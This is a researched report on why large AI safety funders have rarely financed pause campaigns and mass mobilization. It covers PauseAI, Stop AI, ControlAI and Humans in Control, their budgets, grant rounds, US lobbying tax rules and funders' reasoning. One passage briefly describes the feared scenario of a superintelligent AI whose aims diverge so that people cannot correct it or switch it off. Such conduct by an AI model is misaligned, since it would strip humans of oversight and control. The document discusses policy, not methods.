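# Why large AI safety funders have rarely paid for mass mobilization and pause campaigns

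## The funders, the campaigns and the choice between them

A small number of large donors supply most AI safety philanthropy, the private money that pays for work on reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They have spent most of it on technical research, training people to enter the field, and experts who advise governments. Since 2023, groups have appeared that want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Their members march, write to legislators, buy advertisements and recruit volunteers. These groups have received very little of the money, though some large donors support them.

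Donors can fund elite policy work or mass mobilization. Elite policy work tries to shape AI rules through research, expert advice and direct contact with officials, without organizing the public. Mass mobilization means recruiting and organizing many ordinary people to put pressure on governments or companies. People in AI safety have traditionally worked from the inside, with companies, research centers and think tanks, and according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), a worry about being taken seriously has helped to keep them there. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes imagine a meeting in which a policy expert persuades a member of the European Parliament that the danger is real, but she then does nothing because none of her voters has ever written to her about it. Mass mobilization is supposed to get voters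 to write.

### What the campaigners fear and what they want

The fear is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. The campaign group ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Several companies are trying to build something like this, and nobody has a method for controlling it. If its aims differed from those of its makers, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Stop AI, a protest group, compares the position of humans to that of the many less intelligent species humans have driven extinct. Writers on the subject call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. The size of the risk is disputed, and some campaigners are at least as worried about jobs or democracy.

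A pause is a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems until someone can show they are safe. PauseAI (2024) described how one might work. All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval for any large training run, the long computation that produces a model. They could not train a general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless they could guarantee its safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its developers could expect it to outperform GPT-4. Inspectors would track specialized chips, monitor electricity use, visit data centers and encourage whistleblowers.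 Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would stay legal.

Those thresholds are out of date, since the leading models passed GPT-4 long ago, but the same mechanisms would work with other numbers. Verification is the harder problem. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposed a similar treaty and conceded that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

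A ban, unlike a pause, has no built-in end. Politicians have begun to combine the two. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar put forward in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements to the same end, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills against superintelligence in the US and the UK.

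### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it funds. Its staff usually find grantees through their own research rather than open applications.

The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. It mostly advises wealthy people on where to give, but it also runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organized grant rounds since 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, so a dislike of restrictions cannot always explain why large donors are cautious about pause campaigns.

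The Future of Life Institute is both a campaigner and a funder. Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others founded it in 2014, and it had an endowment of about $666 million in 2021. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. PauseAI took its name from that letter. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) identifies the institute as PauseAI's largest single funder, so the protest movement does not rely entirely on small gifts from its members.

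### The campaign groups

**PauseAI.** The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It now has an organized presence in more than 15 countries, and da Rui and Fournes put its total budget over three years at under $600,000. It publicly calls for a binding treaty to pause advanced general-purpose AI. Its volunteers write to politicians and hold lawful demonstrations, the largest of which drew 300 people in London. In February 2026 the group held a conference at the European Parliament. Da Rui and Fournes see demonstrations mainly as a way to show politicians how many voters care and how seriously. They are wary of groups that build on a general hostility to AI. They treat the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, and say PauseAI would back a better one if it turned up.

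**PauseAI US** shares PauseAI's name and central demand but is a separate legal entity with its own leadership. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, founded and runs it. PauseAI US told a donor that one reason for the separation was legal, because it lobbies and has to follow American lobbying rules closely. Volunteers do most of this lobbying. The group trains people to visit their own representatives and ask for a pause, and it counts 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails on its donation page. It also holds demonstrations, the most visible of which was on Capitol Hill in April 2026.

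Around September 2026 the international organization publicly withdrew its support for Elmore's leadership. The passages readers quoted under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* object to attacking people's character rather than criticizing their actions. A donor who gets a request from "PauseAI" now has good reason to ask which organization sent it.

**Stop AI.** Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had taken part in PauseAI and wanted to break the law in peaceful protest. Elmore told Goldman that she threw them out, and in 2024 they started Stop AI. The group wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than any one person across all fields, while PauseAI wants a halt that could be lifted. Stop AI believes that no experiment could ever prove such a system would stay safe forever.

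The rest of its program goes much further than PauseAI's. It calls for governments to destroy existing general-purpose models, outlaw all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and lower the legal limit on training to 10¹² operations. A modern laptop can perform that many in about a second, so the limit, read literally, would outlaw almost all neural networks. Members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the headquarters of Anthropic, another AI developer. The group professes strict nonviolence. It removed both founders in 2025, one of them after an alleged assault on a colleague.

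**ControlAI** began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, Connor Leahy's AI company, and Andrea Miotti runs it. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as the most professional of the activist groups. (Transformer has a stake here, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder and the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher.) ControlAI holds no demonstrations. It wants national laws and international agreements that prohibit superintelligence, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties.

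ControlAI's staff spend much of their time briefing legislators, more than 400 in four countries according to its website. They also address the public. They flew a blimp over the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and they help video creators cover the subject and offer online tools for writing to one's representative. ControlAI (2026) reported that more than 30,000 people had used those tools to send over 160,000 messages. ControlAI therefore does both elite policy work and mass mobilization, and a donor could like one but not the other.

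**Humans in Control** is the newest of the groups. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, became executive director in August. It hopes to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 US presidential election, so that the winner acts on them early in 2029. In the longer term, it wants a verifiable international agreement that bans building superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it, which would in effect be a pause. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit their own teams, mainly in states likely to vote early in the primaries. The group talks about job losses, scams and child safety as well as the larger danger from superintelligence. It accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but not from their founders or top executives.

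### What a grant would pay for

"Funding the movement" can therefore mean paying for quite different things. A donor who pays for a protest gets a crowd and perhaps some news coverage, but has little say over who turns up or what they write on their signs. Someone happy to pay for a permitted march may want nothing to do with a blockade. Advertising gives the donor exact control of the message, and more money buys more advertising. But advertisements don't organize people, and a large campaign funded by a few rich people invites the charge of astroturfing, which means presenting an organized interest as a spontaneous public effort.

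Volunteer lobbying is slower because someone has to recruit constituents, teach them the subject and get them into a legislator's office, and the result depends on how well they speak. Electoral organizing sends the same kind of volunteer to candidates. Humans in Control wants its people to question candidates of every party, and it lists a failure to win trust across party lines among the ways its plan could go wrong. A foundation might reasonably be alarmed by that risk and still think volunteer visits to sitting legislators are a good use of money.

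### What US law allows

American tax law also treats these activities differently. A 501(c)(3) organization can take tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3). ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4), according to the group's *About Us* page. Humans in Control has both. Its 501(c)(3) pays for public education, volunteer training and local chapters, and its 501(c)(4) pays for candidate work that the 501(c)(3) cannot legally fund.

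Private foundations, which usually get their money from a single family or company, face a stricter rule on lobbying than the charities they support. The law firm Caplin & Drysdale's *Private Foundation Grants to Public Charities Engaged in Advocacy on Environmental Issues* explains that a public charity may spend a set portion of its resources on lobbying each year. A private foundation incurs a tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying. In a letter to a charity, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS 2004) defined earmarking as making a grant with an oral or written agreement that the grantee will use it to lobby.

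Without such an agreement, a foundation may give a public charity general support, to spend as it likes, and owes no tax even if the charity later lobbies with the money, according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*. A foundation may also fund a project that includes some lobbying. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, its grants to the project in any year must not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget for that year.

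Suppose a public charity plans a one-year, $300,000 campaign on superintelligence. It budgets $200,000 for public talks and volunteer training and $100,000 for urging Congress to pass the Sanders and Casar bill. A foundation may give the campaign $200,000, so long as nobody has agreed that the money will go to lobbying, an officer of the charity has signed the budget, and the foundation has no reason to doubt the figures. If the charity then lobbies more than it planned, the foundation still owes nothing for that year. But the foundation may not give even $50,000 on the understanding, written or spoken, that it will pay for lobbying for the bill.

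The legal definition of lobbying is also narrower than the everyday one, covering attempts to influence a legislative body. According to the IRS, an appeal to the public generally counts only if it takes a view on specific legislation and calls on people to act. Asking executive branch officials for a new regulation does not count. A rally outside OpenAI's offices against superintelligence in general would probably not be lobbying, but a rally for the Sanders and Casar bill that told people to ring their representatives probably would.

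A foundation's grants to a 501(c)(4) come with more conditions. The grant agreement must forbid spending the money on lobbying, and the foundation must make all reasonable efforts to see that the grantee complies. An individual donor can pay for ControlAI's lobbying in Washington but gives up the tax deduction.

Many foundations are more cautious than the law requires. Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying* (2024), a guide for grantees, calls it unnecessarily restrictive to forbid a public charity to lobby with a grant. Yet many funders include that ban in grants for particular projects, according to Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023). Elmore, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, complained that many of the usual charitable sources exclude her group because it is political. Tax law allows a foundation to give a public charity like hers an unrestricted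 grant, so it can't be the main reason for the reluctance.

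## How much money has gone to public campaigns

From its founding in 2023 to mid-2026, PauseAI spent less in total than Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety on an average day in 2025. Later in 2026, two of the richest donors in the field were expected to give it a combined $1.5 million or so. That would greatly increase PauseAI's budget, but it is a tiny part of what the field spends.

### What the large funders give

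Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million. This estimate adds up the published grants of two of Coefficient's funds, so the true figure is higher if Coefficient made grants it did not publish. The 2026 figures below are projections, and some are based on very little evidence.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
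| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million | Guess from $130 million already granted |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | Its own stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Midpoint of its planned range |
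| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons, a new platform for donors | nothing | $20 million | Size of its first round |

A few smaller funders bring the total to roughly $550 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice because these funders also give through one another. The 2026 total includes the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and is unlikely to fund a campaign to stop the company's main work. Even without the foundation, the field's budget seems to have more than doubled in a year.

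The Future of Life Institute, which has done the most for pause campaigns, is much smaller than Coefficient. Its *Finances* reports that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on its own media and outreach. That $5.8 million was more than nine times what PauseAI had spent in three years.

### PauseAI

Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's spending at under $600,000 over three years, or less than $200,000 a year. Coefficient gave about 2,000 times that annual amount in 2025. Its average grant that year was about $1.8 million, three times PauseAI's three-year total, though a few very large grants probably raise that average.

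The ratio exaggerates the neglect a little, because a volunteer group doesn't need a research laboratory's salaries or computers. PauseAI could not have spent $100 million sensibly in 2024. But in its early years it was trying to build chapters in several countries with two paid contractors, so it was still short of money.

PauseAI's finances improved in September 2025, when it announced funding from the Future of Life Institute and advertised four paid jobs: a policy director, a community manager and leaders for its British and French chapters. It had about 600 members at the time. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes expected PauseAI to run out of money in October, and national chapters had to start raising their own funds. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK estimated that chapter's costs at about £100,000 a year. The global organization had paid all of them until then, but could continue only until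 the end of June.

In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that PauseAI receive $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz, which put PauseAI among the ten largest recipients. It also recommended $38,000 from Tallinn for PauseAI's German chapter. All of this funding is general support, so PauseAI can spend it as it likes.

These are recommendations, and for practical reasons a few of the fund's recommendations never become grants. If Tallinn pays, his share alone will exceed everything PauseAI spent in its first three years, and he will replace the Future of Life Institute as PauseAI's largest known donor.

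Moskovitz's share is more surprising, since he and Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money. It is strong evidence against the idea that Moskovitz refuses to let his money go to pause campaigns. But it isn't evidence that Coefficient's own staff have changed their minds, because the money came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies on outside evaluators.

Da Rui and Fournes had published three possible budgets a few months earlier:

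- **$300,000 a year** would keep the executive team in work and pay for two training conferences.
- **About $1 million a year** would add directors for operations, policy and fundraising, two regional organizers, and seed money for new chapters.
- **About $3.5 million a year** would pay for five regional organizers and PauseAI's first paid campaigns, along with much larger grants to chapters.

The two recommended grants would cover the middle plan for about 18 months.

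### PauseAI US

PauseAI US has had much less success with the same fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In November 2024, PauseAI US (2024) told supporters that it had only enough money to last until the end of the year. The fund had already given it several speculation grants, which are advances it pays before its evaluators finish a round. The group's leaders expected more from the main round but received nothing from it.

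PauseAI US was spending just under $300,000 a year, including $260,000 on salaries. It appealed publicly for $150,000 to fund itself until mid-2025, and later reported that it had raised $100,000. About $90,000 of that was a bitcoin donated by Greg Colbourn, who complained that the big funders were still overwhelmingly focused on technical work. All other donors together gave around $10,000.

Before PauseAI US became a 501(c)(3) charity in its own right, it took tax-deductible gifts through Manifund, a donation platform that kept 5% as a fee. The Future of Life Institute has awarded it $200,000 to raise public awareness and build community engagement. The grant would have covered about eight months of PauseAI US's 2024 budget.

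The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported other advocacy in the 2024 round that gave PauseAI US nothing. It recommended $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies in Washington, and $50,000 for Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group. PauseAI US has not appeared in either of the two main rounds since.

### What the missing grants mean

ControlAI and Stop AI are also missing from the fund's 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds. A group may be missing because it never applied or had money from somewhere else, so its absence doesn't prove that the fund rejected it.

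Each of the twelve evaluators in that round estimated how much good another dollar to each applicant would do, at every level of funding. Tallinn decided how much to trust each evaluator, software used these inputs to propose grants, and he could then make final adjustments. A group can do well under this system with only a few strong supporters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, was recommended for up to $1.6 million, nearly all of it by a panel of three evaluators.

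The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommended funding, above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had planned. No PauseAI organization was on the published list. One of the evaluators was Nate Soares, and PauseAI was holding events in several countries that September to promote his book on the danger of superintelligence. At least one evaluator was therefore probably sympathetic to a halt. Hostility is an unlikely explanation for PauseAI's absence, and it may simply not have applied.

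The grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also suggests that the fund did not object to the demand for a halt. The institute makes that demand through books, research and briefings, and doesn't organize crowds. If the fund was reluctant about anything in 2025, it was more likely about organizing crowds than about the demand itself.

The figures for the PauseAI organizations understate the total that public campaigns have received because they exclude ControlAI. ControlAI's paid staff brief legislators in four countries, so its budget is probably much larger than PauseAI's.

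Humans in Control received $23,000 from Tallinn in the 2026 round. It employs full-time organizers, so most of its money must come from elsewhere. Together with the grants to PauseAI and its German chapter, this brings the round's total for mass mobilization to about $1.56 million, less than a tenth of one percent of what large funders expect to give in 2026. The two main PauseAI organizations had roughly the same share of the 2025 total, if they spent about half a million dollars between them that year. Funding for the campaigns is growing along with funding for other groups.

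### Money set aside for organizing the public

The Future of Life Institute has gone further than any other large funder in supporting public campaigns. In 2025 it offered up to $5 million for public education and grassroots organizing on AI, in grants of $100,000 to $500,000. The institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* lists large protests among the projects it would consider, if applicants had a clear plan and reasons to think it would work. The institute strongly preferred proposals involving professional organizers and warned that overly partisan projects were unlikely to get money.

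It also warned that requests for general support of an existing organization were unlikely to succeed. That is a problem for a small protest group, which mostly needs money to pay its staff.

The program supported 14 projects, and few of them were pause campaigns. It funded PauseAI US and a project to prevent superintelligence and make an international moratorium seem normal. Among the other projects, one organizes trade unions in Germany and Greece, another organizes parents, and a third studies how Buddhist communities might take up AI safety. These other projects may well build public concern about AI, but a donor who wants a treaty to stop AI development could not be sure that the concern would become support for one.

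A new platform, Lightcone Commons, could make it easier for unpopular projects to find money. It uses a simplified version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, and Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its first donors. It expected to handle about $20 million in its first round, which has now closed, and hopes to run a new one every three months.

Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that an evaluator can recommend any organization, including one that has not applied, and nobody can veto the recommendation. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. A campaign group would need to persuade one evaluator and one donor, while at a foundation it might have to persuade a program officer, a director and a board.

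### The Center for AI Policy

Money has been short for some conventional lobbying too. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group, asked Congress for strong AI safety laws, including a licensing system with independent auditors. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices, held eight briefings on Capitol Hill, and got changes into three draft bills. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $288,000 for the center in 2024. The center ran out of money and closed in 2025.

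According to a former employee, the center was partly to blame. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two members of its founding team early on. People who knew the funders told the employee that these failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The employee still thought funders held advocacy to too high a standard, and estimated that less than 3% of AI safety money goes to advocacy of any kind. The employee also estimated that AI governance has three to five researchers for every advocate.

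The estimate comes from an insider arguing for more advocacy money, and it depends a good deal on what counts as advocacy, so it deserves some caution. If it is even roughly right, PauseAI has been competing against better-connected lobbyists for a small part of a small budget.

Some donors will evidently pay for lobbying when they trust the lobbyists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 in 2025 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also lobbies in Washington, after the much larger sum the year before. The center's closure is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that donors won't fund lobbying. It does suggest that holding meetings instead of marches was not enough to keep a group open.

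### Who pays for the campaigns

Most of the known money for pause campaigns comes from large gifts, although people sometimes say these campaigns depend on small donations because big donors won't fund them.

| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Jaan Tallinn | $1,017,000 (recommended) | 2026 |
| PauseAI | Dustin Moskovitz | $480,000 (recommended) | 2026 |
| PauseAI US | Future of Life Institute | $200,000 | 2025 program |
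| PauseAI US | Greg Colbourn | about $90,000 | 2024 |
| PauseAI Germany | Jaan Tallinn | $38,000 (recommended) | 2026 |
| Humans in Control | Jaan Tallinn | $23,000 (recommended) | 2026 |

The money also comes from fewer people than it appears from the table. Tallinn sits on the Future of Life Institute's five-member board and has previously given to it. The institute's largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who has no say in its decisions. Part of his 2021 gift serves as an endowment, and the institute used such funds to cover its 2025 deficit. Most of the known support for pause campaigns therefore comes from a handful of technology and cryptocurrency fortunes.

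PauseAI France comes closest to being an exception. It has more than a hundred paying members and pays its own staff, and da Rui and Fournes call it the federation's first self-sustaining chapter. If other chapters could do the same, the movement would depend much less on the preferences of a few rich donors. Most chapters still depend on a central office that, in mid-2026, was a few months from running out of money.

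### What the groups say they lack

The groups mostly want to hire people. Da Rui and Fournes report that around 200 people a month apply to volunteer with PauseAI, and that the federation as a whole gets newcomers faster than it can take them in, although some chapters have room. These claims come from a fundraising appeal, so a donor might want to know how many of each month's applicants are still active six months later. But the groups' budgets are consistent with the claims, since most of the new posts are for people who would recruit and train volunteers or take over fundraising from the organizers.

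The sums can be very small. Humans in Control applied for $25,000 to $75,000 for its student program. With $25,000, it would start at least four campus chapters, usually with about $2,000 each, and pay for training, travel and materials. Existing staff would supervise the students at no extra cost. With $75,000, it could have up to ten chapters and hold a larger student gathering.

Humans in Control (2026) said that gifts to its 501(c)(4) were especially useful for its election work. It also asked for large multi-year commitments to support its staff and small regular gifts to broaden its donor base.

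More money would still leave some doubt about whether the approach works. Humans in Control has found people willing to volunteer, but it doesn't yet know whether they will stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that can carry on without close direction from paid staff.

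## The funders' case for expert policy work

According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the movement has traditionally kept the public out on purpose, for what seemed like good strategic reasons. Coefficient Giving has published little about how it judges public campaigns, as one of its staff has conceded. The best account of its reasoning comes from posts and comments that staff wrote as personal views, many written when it was still called Open Philanthropy.

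Luke Muehlhauser, whose team recommends Coefficient's grants for AI governance and policy, largely shares the campaigners' fear. Since 2010 he has thought that superintelligence built under anything like present conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he is less sure when he takes other people's views into account. He wants those who are more certain to argue "loudly and repeatedly", and he calls the lack of political will the greatest barrier to action that would reduce the risk.

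But he credits most concrete progress to dozens of people who have worked for years, mostly out of public view. His examples are:

- the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models
- the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which tells makers of general-purpose models how to comply
- responsible scaling policies, in which companies set out the safeguards they think more capable models need
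- export controls on advanced chips and on the machines that make them
- some lines of technical safety research.

He concedes that the list is arguable, and the scaling policies are voluntary. He adds that writings about AI risk had influenced many of these people years earlier. He thinks public argument may be necessary but is "far from sufficient". Its effect is limited while the evidence is unclear, AI has automated little of the economy, and its failures have killed few people. This reason for doubting public argument will weaken as AI changes more of ordinary life.

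In late 2024 Muehlhauser said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to training people and to basic research, and less to advocacy for particular measures, because the organization was very unsure how large the risk was, when it might arrive and what would reduce it. He still thought the leading companies needed substantial regulation, and said his grantees regularly proposed rules that nearly all of those companies opposed.

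He warned people against guessing why Open Philanthropy had turned a group down. The funder declined the vast majority of proposals, and most of the guesses he had heard were wrong.

### Which advocacy the staff liked

Open Philanthropy did fund some advocacy. A member of its AI governance team named the Washington think tank Institute for Progress and the policy analyst Sam Hammond as grantees. Both had a record of explaining policy ideas to the right people and understood the technical problems. Staff also spent time finding more signatories for a very public project, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, before it was published.

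The same staff member had mixed feelings about the campaign groups. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter had started a public conversation in Europe, which made it easier for The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, to talk to officials. PauseAI had done well to hand Meta employees copies of a research paper at a protest, and raising awareness of catastrophic risk seemed "really good". The public also seemed to like the idea of a pause, but calling for one might backfire with the experts whom officials consult. The activists also sometimes overstated or simplified their claims.

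The clearest complaint was about ControlAI, which had attacked responsible scaling policies as counterproductive. The staff member agreed the policies were insufficient but feared such attacks would discourage companies from adopting them at all.

The staff member did not promise money for the work they praised. They liked more advocacy than they thought Open Philanthropy should fund, partly because Open Philanthropy was sometimes the wrong funder for a project.

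Muehlhauser said that when strong proposals didn't suit Good Ventures, which had by then withdrawn from some areas, his team recommended them to other donors. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists and in the past year had helped direct tens of millions of dollars of their money to work on catastrophic risks, including AI. These donors declined most of its recommendations. One critic estimated that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, which Muehlhauser denied, particularly for his own team. A campaign that Good Ventures won't fund may therefore still be recommended to other donors, but its chance of getting money from them is probably low.

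### Karnofsky on pausing

In October 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out his personal views on a pause in *We're Not Ready*. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

He wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced systems soon and on their current course. His ideal pause was global and had the force of law. It would stop general improvements in AI, whether from larger models or better algorithms, and production of the most useful hardware. It might last for decades, with short restarts. This is at least as strict as what PauseAI asks for.

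He worried that campaigners would ask for this and get a "partial pause" instead. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A ban on large training runs might let chips and algorithms keep improving, making progress extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Or careful developers might obey a rule full of loopholes while careless ones raced ahead.

He thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no international agreement yet. He thought a pause by executive order, which the next president would probably cancel, would be bad. He wasn't confident about either guess. The version he preferred depends on public support, which the campaigns are trying to build.

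Karnofsky put his own effort into responsible scaling policies because people who disagreed about the size of the risk might still agree to pause under certain conditions. He expected that stricter regulation would also be necessary. In a footnote, he said at least someone should campaign for a pause, partly to learn whether the public would respond.

He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its scaling policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms. The new version, published in February 2026, dropped the implied commitment to pause even if competitors continued. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous.

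Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He described a "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone that they are dangerous. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that a particular risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that stopped alone in that position would look deluded and would encourage its rivals.

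This argument is about one company stopping alone, and it leaves open what he thinks of a pause imposed by law. He still wants regulation strong enough to keep the risks low. He had hoped that scaling policies would help build a consensus for it, and he is "sad and disappointed" at how little interest there is. He also admits that the early thinking behind the policies overestimated political will. Scaling policies were an inside strategy that lacked the political will it needed, so they are hard to cite as a reason to spend more on inside strategies.

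Joe Carlsmith, who also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, is closer to the campaigners. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he calls widespread political will the "first and most central bottleneck" and supports informing people around the world about the danger. He wants governments to be able to stop AI development if they need to, but he doesn't think the field should give up technical research to campaign for that.

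### Good rules need technical detail

A law against dangerous AI has to define which systems are dangerous, and this is easy to get wrong. One critic complained that PauseAI's website suggested requiring approval for models above a certain size and gave a billion parameters as an example, which is small enough that the critic could have trained such a model personally.

Even a sensible limit on computing power goes out of date. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could catch up in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow the research behind these gains, but the limit would still have to tighten over time, and somebody has to work out by how much,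 which can't be done through a march.

The campaigners' best reply is that governments aren't short of draft rules. The head of a think tank argues in *The current bottleneck is political will not research* that policymakers are still worried about the wrong risks, though the think tank does outreach to change this, so its head has an interest in saying so. Karnofsky has found that officials care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry, and he doesn't think any regulation requiring specific, ambitious safeguards has come close to passing. Better drafting would not change that. Voters can also demand a law and leave details such as the thresholds to experts.

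Drafting rules carefully also takes years, as does revising them once people find the loopholes. In 2023 Karnofsky thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and that if it did, adequate protections could not be ready in time. On that timescale, passing a rough law soon may be better than waiting for a good one, unless the rough law's flaws produce the partial pause he feared.

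### Officials trust experts

Legislators have little time for any one subject, so they rely on signs that a proposal is credible and that experts agree on it. Trevor Levin of Open Philanthropy has argued that, as a result, someone who makes a radical demand can make allies with modest demands look unreasonable too, and that people in AI safety underrate this danger. In his experience, the more effective people in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for next time. He said he knew of little systematic evidence either way.

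Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's lobbying program, writes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction from AI. In his view, think tanks worry too much about respectability because they mistakenly assume that policymakers need careful persuasion. If he is right, experts waste their meetings with policymakers when they don't mention extinction.

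Others reply that public opinion, not trust, moves politicians. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that politicians are very scared of it, and especially of being blamed for a disaster that people had warned them about. Large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue lacks salience, meaning that it doesn't matter enough to people compared with other issues.

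Levin and Wiblin could both be right. Officials will probably ask experts what to do once they decide to act on AI, but they may not decide to act until voters seem to care.

A strategy of small wins needs time for the wins to add up. Vael Gates, the founder of Humans in Control, writes in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that the window for slowing AI down is probably short, and that new money would be useful in weeks rather than months. Levin's approach is reasonable for someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s, but harder to defend for someone who expects it before the next presidential election.

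### Failed advocacy can do harm

A failed campaign may leave things worse than before if officials come to associate AI safety with exaggeration or if opponents start to organize, whereas a failed research project usually just wastes some money and a few people's time.

The risk of a setback can change which grant is better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a research grant has a 10% chance of producing a benefit worth 10 units and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected value is 1. A campaign with a 20% chance of producing the same benefit would be worth 2 if failure did no harm. But if the campaign also has a 15% chance of causing a setback worth minus 10, its expected value falls to 0.5, and it is the worse grant even though it is twice as likely to succeed. The two grants would be equally good if the chance of a setback were 10%, and a donor could easily misjudge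 that chance by five percentage points.

The Open Philanthropy staff member who assessed the campaign groups was "very, very nervous" about using bad arguments to win quick victories, and noted that even Congress had begun to worry that AI safety arguments lacked rigor. In a discussion of Levin's view, one reader cited as an example Yudkowsky's public remarks about attacking data centers, which the reader thought had caused a backlash.

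Still, the staff member concluded that people should do the kind of advocacy they are good at. Someone who knows Congress should meet congressional staff, a good writer might start a blog, and experienced animal welfare campaigners could apply their methods to AI. By that reasoning, the risk of harm is a reason to fund skilled campaigners, although mass movements bring extra risks that skill may not remove, such as demands that change as new people join.

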